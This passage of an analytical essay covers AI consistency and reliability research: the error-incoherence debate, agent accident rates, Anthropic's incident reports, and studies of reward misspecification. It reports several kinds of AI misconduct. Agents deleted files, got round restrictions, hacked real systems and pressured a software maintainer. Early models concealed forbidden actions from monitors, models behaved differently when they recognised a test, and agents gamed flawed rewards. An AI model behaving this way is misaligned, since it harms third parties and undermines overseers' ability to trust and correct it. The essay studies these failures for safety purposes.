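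Their clearest finding was that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty could explain some of this, because models reason for longer on harder questions. To allow for that, the researchers compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate. Difficulty can't explain that difference, but a model may sometimes reason for a long time because its reasoning is already confused.

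Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. It improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with more room to reason catch more of their own mistakes.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on how hard the questions were. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model had reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on the easiest questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias and variance both fell as the models grew, but on the hardest questions variance fell more slowly than bias. Gemma 3 also became more error-incoherent with size on the hardest questions, while Llama 3 did not. Across the Qwen3 models,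 reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by stepping downhill. Each trained model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and bias shrank faster with size than variance did. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. However, these models always chose the step they considered most probable, so a model started twice from the same point would have followed the same path. The experiment therefore measured variance between starting points, not between repeated attempts.

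Finally, they tested the effect of combining several attempts by collecting 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and averaging up to 32 at a time. Averaging *E* attempts divided the variance by roughly *E* and did not change the bias. Averaging four attempts by each of the hypothetical models above would reduce Model A's error from 0.40 to 0.25 and Model B's from 0.05 to 0.02. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an agent's deletion of a database.

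### A critique and a new name

A critic soon argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the results on model size were mixed at best. In most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. Gemma 3, for example, became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of questions and only slightly less consistent on the hardest group.

The critic also objected to the original paper's name for its ratio, "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests an agent too confused to pursue a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost 100 per cent while hardly ever going wrong, so a high score is no reason to think that a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because its behaviour never varies. Another commenter noted that varied behaviour can be skilful, since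 the best way to play rock, paper, scissors against a good opponent is to choose at random.

Bias is just as easy to misread, because it may come from inability, from an aim of the model's own, or from a training objective that didn't match what its designers wanted. Hägele and colleagues linked bias to misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong goal, but their smallest models missed the bottom of the bowl because they couldn't follow the path, and it would be odd to call them misaligned. Better abilities should remove only the part of bias that comes from inability, and a list of wrong answers doesn't show how large that part is.

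The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. Systems that reliably optimize one fixed thing are a tiny fraction of all the possible systems that change over time. The critic responded by quoting output from Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.5, which said the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English. Developers train systems to be useful rather than picking them at random, and models write good English as a result.

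David Johnston, a commenter, defended the experiments by arguing that a model with strong general abilities and the wrong goal would usually know the best way to pursue that goal, and so would fail in the same way each time. Varied failures are therefore some evidence against this kind of model. The critic replied that a deceptive model could look friendly and inconsistent while anyone was measuring it. Johnston conceded that the paper offers only "extremely weak evidence" that far more powerful systems would be muddled rather than deliberately plotting. That seems right, given how far the tested models were from the ones people worry about.

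One of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of ICLR, the conference that accepted it, still uses the term "incoherence", but the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post about the paper, the researchers call the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent" and describe the result for long tasks as their most robust finding.

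The new name also separates their measure from relative coherence (how well an agent's parts fit together) and absolute coherence (how much it can put together at all). Someone who crams a mathematics textbook can solve more problems but may not see how the new theorems connect to anything else, which would make them more capable but less relatively coherent. An infant can do only a few things, which are all easily seen as ways of getting food and sleep. The raters in 2023 probably had something like relative coherence in mind, and it may well decline as an agent gains more parts to arrange.

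Absolute coherence matters more for whether an agent can carry out a large plan. A decline in absolute coherence would be surprising while AI companies are training models to complete longer tasks. Error-incoherence measures neither kind of coherence. A model that gave the same muddled answer thirty times would score 0. If attempts were graded only as pass or fail, a model that completed an enormous project in nine attempts out of ten would score 90 per cent.

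### Why the score rises with accuracy

In the unit-test example, the model passed 70 per cent of the time and its error-incoherence was also 70 per cent. The two numbers always match for a single pass-or-fail test. If the model passes with probability *p*, then

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) = *p*

so its error-incoherence rises automatically as it gets better at the test, until it stops failing altogether.

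In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues found a similar problem with the multiple-choice results. When a model's most common answer is correct, the method counts nearly all of its error as variance, however rare the errors are. To demonstrate this, they made up sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original researchers' code.

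| Correct answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores highest in the table, above one that spreads its answers evenly over the three options.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question disagree and how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same happened on GPQA. By these more direct measures, the larger models were more consistent even on hard questions, so the original data give little support to the claim that larger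 models are less consistent.

The finding about long reasoning holds up better. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest. Lower accuracy would tend to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose, so their answers must have become more variable in absolute terms as well as relative to their total error.

### Tests of models from 2026

Researchers have since studied newer models with other measures. These models rarely contradict themselves on short, clear questions, but their results on long tasks can vary widely.

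Graham and colleagues asked 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, each of 175 short questions 20 times. One question was whether someone who finds a lost wallet may keep the cash and post the wallet back. Another AI model then grouped each set of 20 answers into positions, counting two positions as different only if no one could sincerely hold both. The models took an average of 1.06 positions per question, and each model took only one position on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions. The researchers chose questions on which a contradiction would be hard to excuse, and they acknowledge that developers may have trained their models to answer such questions in particular ways. The result therefore doesn't show how consistent the models are on difficult problems.

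Training can also destroy consistency without making a model less capable. The same researchers tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow sets of examples. One version, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible answers when they asked it 20 times who it was. It had also lost some mathematical ability, but other versions often contradicted themselves without losing any. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency in the two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers.

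Long projects give a model many more chances to diverge. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, which worked for hours or days on research and engineering problems. On one programming problem, eight runs of the same agent finished with scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and extra computing time didn't close the gap. Each run tended to settle on one approach and keep refining it, so the agent was fairly consistent within a run but inconsistent between runs. The spread also varied by problem, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2 per cent of the average score on one problem and 39 per cent on another.

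Cai and colleagues reduced this spread with a method that resembles averaging. They periodically started four copies of the agent from the same files but with an empty chat history, let them work for a while, and continued with the best. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.78 for the same computing budget, and the typical spread between runs fell from 0.26 to 0.16. The method requires a reliable way to score the copies and work that can be safely discarded.

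Results on office software tasks show the same sensitivity to early choices. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got widely different scores on three attempts at one personnel task, including a zero. Scores varied most on complicated tasks that involved several applications. But another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three attempts at an expenses task.

Some failures of very capable models are just as repeatable. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted everyday hazards in the simulated apps that agents were using, such as an email from a friend asking for a different password from the one the user had chosen. Without the hazards, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93 per cent of tasks on a single attempt. With all of them present, it succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 44 per cent of tasks, and failed all four on the rest. The strongest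 models also became less consistent when the hazards were present, so the hazards increased both repeatable and inconsistent errors.

Forecasting errors can be systematic too. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested tended to predict later dates for scientific results than the dates they appeared. The median error ranged from four months to more than two years. Averaging repeated forecasts from such a model would mostly reduce random variation without correcting this bias.

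Switching on a model's reasoning can make its wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) gave two Qwen3 models the same questions with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the smaller model, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 per cent on one set of mathematics problems. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning makes errors less consistent, which compares long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none.

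With reasoning on, there were also far fewer questions that the models got wrong on most attempts, so users would still do better to leave it on. But people often ask a model the same question several times and trust the most common answer. If five attempts out of nine give the same wrong answer, a majority vote will select it, and the agreement will make it look more trustworthy than it is.

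## Whether more capable AI agents cause more accidents

An AI agent's mistakes can do damage before anyone checks its work, because it can send emails, edit databases and spend money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought some for $31.43, although OpenAI had designed it to ask users before making a purchase. An accident here means any action that the agent's principal did not want, whether from a misunderstanding, a slip or a decision to get round a restriction.

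The harm from accidents depends on how many tasks agents do, how often they go wrong and how much damage they do each time:

total harm = tasks × accidents per task × harm per accident

A company could use its own records to do the reach-times-share calculation in this form. If a new agent has a quarter as many accidents per task as its predecessor but does ten times as many tasks, and each accident takes three times as long to fix, it will cause 7.5 times as much repair work.

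The accident rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer Claude models took noticeably more actions on hard tasks. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident per action, it will have an accident in about 0.2 per cent of 20-action tasks and about 2 per cent of 200-action tasks.

### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent's average success rate is a poor measure of the accidents it causes, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted database both count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, and developed twelve metrics for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

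| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, whether they use the same mix of actions, whether they take those actions in the same order, and whether they cost similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when its tools fail, when the format of its tools or data changes, and when a user rewords the request |
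| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (calibration), whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails (discrimination), and how far its confidence is from the actual results on average (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent keeps to its rules, and how severe its violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score alone standing for predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average can hide a rare disaster. They calculate safety as

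safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity)

This covers the rate of accidents and, roughly, the harm each one does, but not the number of tasks. The measure of harm is crude because it counts a low-severity violation as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. The worst possible violation therefore counts only four times as much as a trivial one, a ratio that would probably seem far too low to someone who had lost a database.

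Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. The models did 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. Each model tried every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

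Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts. They usually took the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which matters if something interrupts an agent after charging a customer's card but before checking the stock. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between attempts.

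The results on safety were better. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and the most capable model from each developer broke the fewest. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Accuracy and reliability on newer models

The same researchers have since added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. All four are clearly more accurate than the models they replaced, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no more reliable than their predecessors. The table sorts the tracker's 15 agents by accuracy and gives the average for each group of five.

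| | Five least accurate | Middle five | Five most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Tasks with a violation | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| Average severity of violations | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

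Accuracy more than doubles from the first group to the last, while reliability rises by about a sixth. But the two scales aren't really comparable, because even the weakest agents score about 0.9 for robustness, which leaves them little room to improve.

The reliability score may also overstate the reliability of the more capable agents. Most of its rise comes from the Brier score, which improves automatically with accuracy. An agent that always reported 90 per cent confidence would score 0.45 if it were right 33 per cent of the time and 0.81 if it were right 77 per cent of the time, even if it were no better at predicting its own failures. Discrimination doesn't have this problem, and it has barely improved. The most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than chance, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which of its results to check.

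The consistency figures need similar care. Several readers noticed that the preprint's formula gave an agent zero for outcome consistency on any task where its five attempts didn't all end the same way. The researchers replaced it with

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds four times out of five now gets 0.36 instead of 0. But this formula also rewards accuracy once an agent succeeds more than half the time. Raising the success rate on a task from 70 to 90 per cent lifts the score from 0.16 to 0.64.

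The last two rows are the most useful for judging accidents. The most accurate agents broke a rule in about a fifth as many tasks as the least accurate, so a company that switched from the least accurate to the most accurate could give its agents almost five times as much work before the number of violations rose. The severity of the violations showed no clear trend. The violations also occurred in test environments, where every agent has the same permissions, so the results don't measure how much more damage an agent does when its owner gives it more permissions.

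### Task length at 50 and 80 per cent success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to how long each task takes a person. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50 per cent, and its 80 per cent horizon is defined the same way.

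Models can rank differently on the two horizons. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, they were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. Opus 4.5 was well ahead at 50 per cent and slightly behind at 80 per cent, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the smaller difference may be noise.

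Some gap between the two horizons is inevitable, but this one is larger than task length alone would explain. If Opus 4.5 had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes. The estimated 80 per cent horizon is only 27 minutes, which means that it failed on some short tasks while finishing some much longer ones. Giving such an agent shorter tasks therefore prevents fewer failures than a manager might hope.

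Newer agents can do longer tasks but are still much more reliable on simple ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as highly capable but not fully reliable at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. It described the model as reliable at a smaller set of simpler tasks. Most of these failures are not accidents, since an agent that gives up on a task may leave everything as it was.

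### Claude Mythos Preview and the mountaineering guide

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners. In the system card, which reports its tests of the model, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had ever released "by a significant margin", but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released.

Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. She is more careful than a novice, but her clients may be in more danger overall because they hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to the most remote and dangerous parts of the mountain.

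Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability increased the risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request, and this model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Capable models also tend to solve problems in ways the average user wouldn't expect, which makes their work harder to oversee. And people have an incentive to give a more useful model more powerful tools and watch it less closely. These reasons would apply even if the model went wrong no more often per task.

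Anthropic's tests suggested that Mythos Preview went wrong less often than earlier models. In one test, it had to finish a difficult simulated job under time pressure, with nobody to ask and a destructive shortcut available. It took a destructive action in 0.3 per cent of trials and was ineffective in another 0.5 per cent, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe solution. Both rates were lower than those of every earlier model in the test. Counting the ineffective trials matters because a model could otherwise get a perfect safety score by refusing to do anything.

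Anthropic also monitored how its own staff used the model. It found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses (fewer than 100 per million), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. It still recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one test, and it stopped all similar tests, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes.

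Nearly all of these incidents involved earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic then retrained. Anthropic attributed the increase in incidents to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour by those earlier versions. This fits the guide comparison, but Anthropic had not predicted it. A 24-hour testing period before the model's internal release missed the most worrying behaviour. The incidents occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which the company's automated tests could not easily imitate. The 0.3 per cent figure comes from a simulation with the same weakness.

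The guide comparison also leaves out a protection that climbers have. A guide on the same rope shares her clients' danger, whereas an AI model loses nothing when it deletes someone's files.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers harmful actions that conflict with the model's intended values, such as tampering with safety research, but not honest mistakes. A model could therefore receive a very low risk rating and still cause many ordinary accidents.

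### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

In June 2026 Anthropic released a more capable model as Mythos 5, for trusted partners, and as Fable 5, for the public, with extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test that used real coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off each session just before the destructive action and let different models continue it in a simulation for up to eight actions.

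Mythos 5 acted destructively about as often as Mythos Preview, and more often than Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Its destructive actions also tended to affect more people, for example by changing a shared database instead of code on one user's machine. Anthropic called this an apparent regression, but said destructive behaviour remained rare because it flagged only 1 to 2 per cent of sessions. That figure can't be compared with April's 0.3 per cent, which came from a different test.

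The rate of destructive actions has both fallen and risen as Anthropic's models improved. It fell from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported a substantial reduction from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but the rate was higher for Mythos 5 than for Opus 4.8. Differences in training probably explain much of this variation. Better understanding isn't enough to prevent the accidents, because Anthropic's analysis of activity inside the models suggests that they often recognize an unwanted action as a violation while taking it.

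Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models are cheaper than version 5.1, up to 30 per cent faster, and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Lower prices and new abilities encourage people to give AI agents more tasks, so the number of accidents could rise even if the rate per task stayed the same.

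Tests are also becoming a less reliable way to measure the rate, because models increasingly recognize them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the new system card, which reports that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Suppose a model acts recklessly in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 43 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be 0.57 per cent, a little over half the true rate.

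Tests could also overstate how badly a model behaves, because it may behave worse when it thinks nobody can get hurt. In a simulated vending machine business, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". In an essay, cheema complains that Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

### Accidents on real systems

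Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four accidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models were also running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released versions.

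In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

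Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, far higher than any rate in the system cards, but it comes from a single exercise that called for hacking, with the usual safeguards off. With so few runs, the underlying rate for that exercise could plausibly be from 11 to 35 per cent. In October, AISI published results from replaying the scenario. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the testers told it the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much safer they would be in real use.

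On 9 October, Anthropic further disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests. One of the models was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and much less capable than Mythos 5. It sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Evidently, even a less capable agent can cause this kind of accident if it can fill in an online form.

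None of these accidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, partly because the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

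METR reviewed the August report and published its conclusions in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If METR is right, the risk will grow as the models become more capable unless the safeguards and training also improve. This is a reason to doubt that control improves with capability, although METR assessed the risk of catastrophe, not the rate of everyday accidents.

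### A rising rate, wider use or better detection

A growing list of known accidents doesn't establish that agents are getting more dangerous, because the length of the list also depends on how many accidents people notice:

known accidents = tasks × accidents per task × chance of detection

If a company records 10 accidents one year and 40 the next, its agents may have become four times as accident-prone, they may have done four times as many tasks, or the company may have started catching 80 per cent of accidents instead of 20 per cent.

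Better detection explains part of the record for 2026. One of the four cases of unauthorized access happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found the other three. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using software to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as severe. This is some evidence against a large backlog of unnoticed serious accidents, provided the search would have detected them.

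The rate found in the same search depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. Neither is the rate for ordinary use, because the smaller set contained only cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and the larger one included a great many transcripts in which it had little or no opportunity to break into anything.

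Accidents can also become harder to detect as models improve. An early version of Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. In rare cases, early versions also tried to conceal actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden. If later models became better at hiding what they do, the number of known accidents could fall while the actual number rose.

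Wider use and better detection seem to explain the evidence better than a general rise in accidents per task does. In comparable tests, the accident rate has fallen more often than it has risen, and Anthropic attributed the Mythos Preview incidents mainly to wider use. The increase from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 is an exception. These conclusions are tentative because nearly all the figures come from one developer, which designed most of the tests and changed them between models.

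Better data could separate the three explanations. To check whether the rate per task is changing, a developer could keep a fixed set of tasks secret and run every new model on it, with the same permissions and the same judge. The set should include tasks for teams of agents, because a model's behaviour on its own poorly predicts how its teams behave. AISI's replays are a small example of this approach.

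To measure the effect of wider use, developers would have to publish how many tasks their agents do and how many of those tasks allow an agent to delete data, spend money or contact strangers. Waymo can divide its crashes by the miles its cars have driven on similar streets. Anthropic's system cards, by contrast, report rates as shares of responses, simulated jobs or coding sessions. Without task counts, these rates can't be compared with one another or turned into a total.

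A company can test its detection by planting known accidents in its records. If its monitors find 60 of 100 planted accidents and it has 30 real ones on record, about 50 real accidents probably occurred, as long as the planted ones are as hard to spot as the real ones. The company should also run each new detector on old transcripts and list accidents by the date they happened. Otherwise, a case like January's unauthorized access, if first detected in August, will look like evidence that models got worse in August.

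Reports from outsiders would be a further check because they don't depend on the developer's own monitoring, but they would miss many accidents. For example, the Philadelphia police website marked Claude's false tip as spam, and the accident wasn't discovered for two months.

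## When good steering serves the wrong goal

An agent can succeed at what it was aiming for and still produce a result the principal didn't intend. An AI model that works around a restriction to finish a task, for example, is steering well toward finishing it, and only the principal has a reason to regret the result. More skill would make such a model more likely to finish the task but no more likely to respect the restriction.

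*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asks a genie to turn everything he touches into gold. The genie grants the wish exactly, so Midas's food, water and daughter turn to gold as well. A genie whose magic worked only one time in ten would have done him much less harm.

### Success for the agent and success for the principal

Suppose a company wants to solve its customers' problems but scores its AI support agent by how many tickets it closes. The agent gets 100 tickets a day and can close a ticket only by solving the problem, which it does for 60 of them. The company then installs a more capable agent that could solve 80, but this agent discovers that it can close any ticket by marking it as a duplicate. It closes all 100 and solves only 30.

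The success rate has risen from 60 to 100 per cent if we count closed tickets, but has halved if we count solved problems. Closing an unsolved ticket is an intended effect for the new agent but an unintended one for the company. The agent's aim here means whatever outcome its behaviour reliably produces as circumstances change, so the agent can have an aim without wanting things as people do.

Let *p* be the chance that an agent reaches its own goal, *G* what reaching it is worth to the principal, and *M* what a miss is worth. Then

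expected value to the principal = *M* + *p* × (*G* − *M*)

Better steering raises *p*, the probability that the agent succeeds. This helps the principal if the payoff from success, *G*, is greater than the payoff from a miss, *M*, and hurts the principal if it is smaller. For example, if the principal loses 10 units when the agent succeeds and nothing when it misses, raising *p* from 20 to 90 per cent raises the expected loss from 2 units to 9.

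People usually give AI systems goals they want reached, so *G* normally starts out greater than *M*. But *G* also depends on how the agent reaches the goal, and a more capable agent has more ways to do so. For example, the company was right to value closed tickets until an agent could close them without helping anyone.

### Two gaps between behaviour and intention

*The Hot Mess of AI*, which separates a model's consistent error (bias) from its inconsistent error (variance), also divides bias into two parts:

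bias = (model's behaviour − training objective) + (training objective − what the designers meant)

The training objective is the score that training pushes the model to increase. The term *learning gap* could describe how far the model departs from this objective, and *specification gap* how far the objective departs from what the designers meant.

For example, designers might want 200-word summaries, but graders prefer longer ones, so the training objective favours 260 words. The table shows summary lengths, in words, for three hypothetical models.

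| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 150 | 200 | 260 |
| Learning gap | −110 | −60 | 0 |
| Specification gap | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Bias | −50 | 0 | +60 |
| Variance | 1,600 | 900 | 100 |
| Error (bias² + variance) | 4,100 | 900 | 3,700 |

The medium model serves the designers best because its imperfect learning happens to cancel the flaw in the objective. The large model has learned the objective perfectly, and its error is four times the medium model's. Its answers are also very consistent. Variance makes up only about 3 per cent of its error, so asking it again won't help.

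More training and larger models shrink the learning gap because training keeps comparing the model's output with the objective. The number 200 isn't part of that comparison, so the specification gap stays the same until the designers notice it and change the objective. Hägele and colleagues worry that, as variance and the learning gap go to zero, the specification gap will account for most of the errors of capable models wherever the objective is poor. They believed that their own tasks, such as exam questions and software tests, had no meaningful specification gap, so their experiments didn't measure one.

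### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and training strengthens the ones that earn high scores. In simulation, their agents controlled cars in traffic, set restrictions during a COVID-19 outbreak, gave insulin to a diabetic patient, or flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine flawed "proxy" rewards to train the agents, then judged the agents by a "true" reward that represented what a designer would want.

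| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalizes harm to health too lightly | No | No |
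| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes rough movement too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Ignores the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

The researchers mainly varied model size, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, larger models earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

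In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Smaller models merged, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger models stopped the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never had to slow down. If 20 highway cars slowed from 30 metres per second to 27 to let one car in, all 21 cars would average 27. If the merging car stayed on the ramp, the average would be 28.6, but that car would never join the highway.

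This behaviour was hard to predict from tests on the smaller models. The proxy and the true reward were also strongly correlated in most of the simulations, so a designer can't rule out such a failure by checking that the two usually rise together.

The COVID-19 result is more debatable. The larger model imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It earned less true reward because that reward included a political penalty for restricting people before they could see the danger. Someone who gave less weight to that penalty might prefer the larger model.

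Riverraid is a clear counterexample. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger models flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents did exploit a bug that left the plane stationary at the start while the game went on.

Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of capability. In the version of Riverraid that penalized rough movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table records no fall for that proxy. The count of five may therefore depend on which kind of capability one increases. It also doesn't estimate how often real objectives fail, since the researchers wrote flawed ones on purpose. Their agents had no information about the world outside the simulation, including the fact that people use roads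 to get somewhere.

### Optimizing a learned reward too far

Developers can't ask a person to judge every answer a language model gives in training, so they often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then optimize the language model's answers for a high reward-model score, which is only a proxy for what people like.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when developers optimize too hard for a proxy reward. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimized answers against these proxies and tracked both the proxy scores and the true reward.

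Their simplest method was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The true reward followed the formula

true reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

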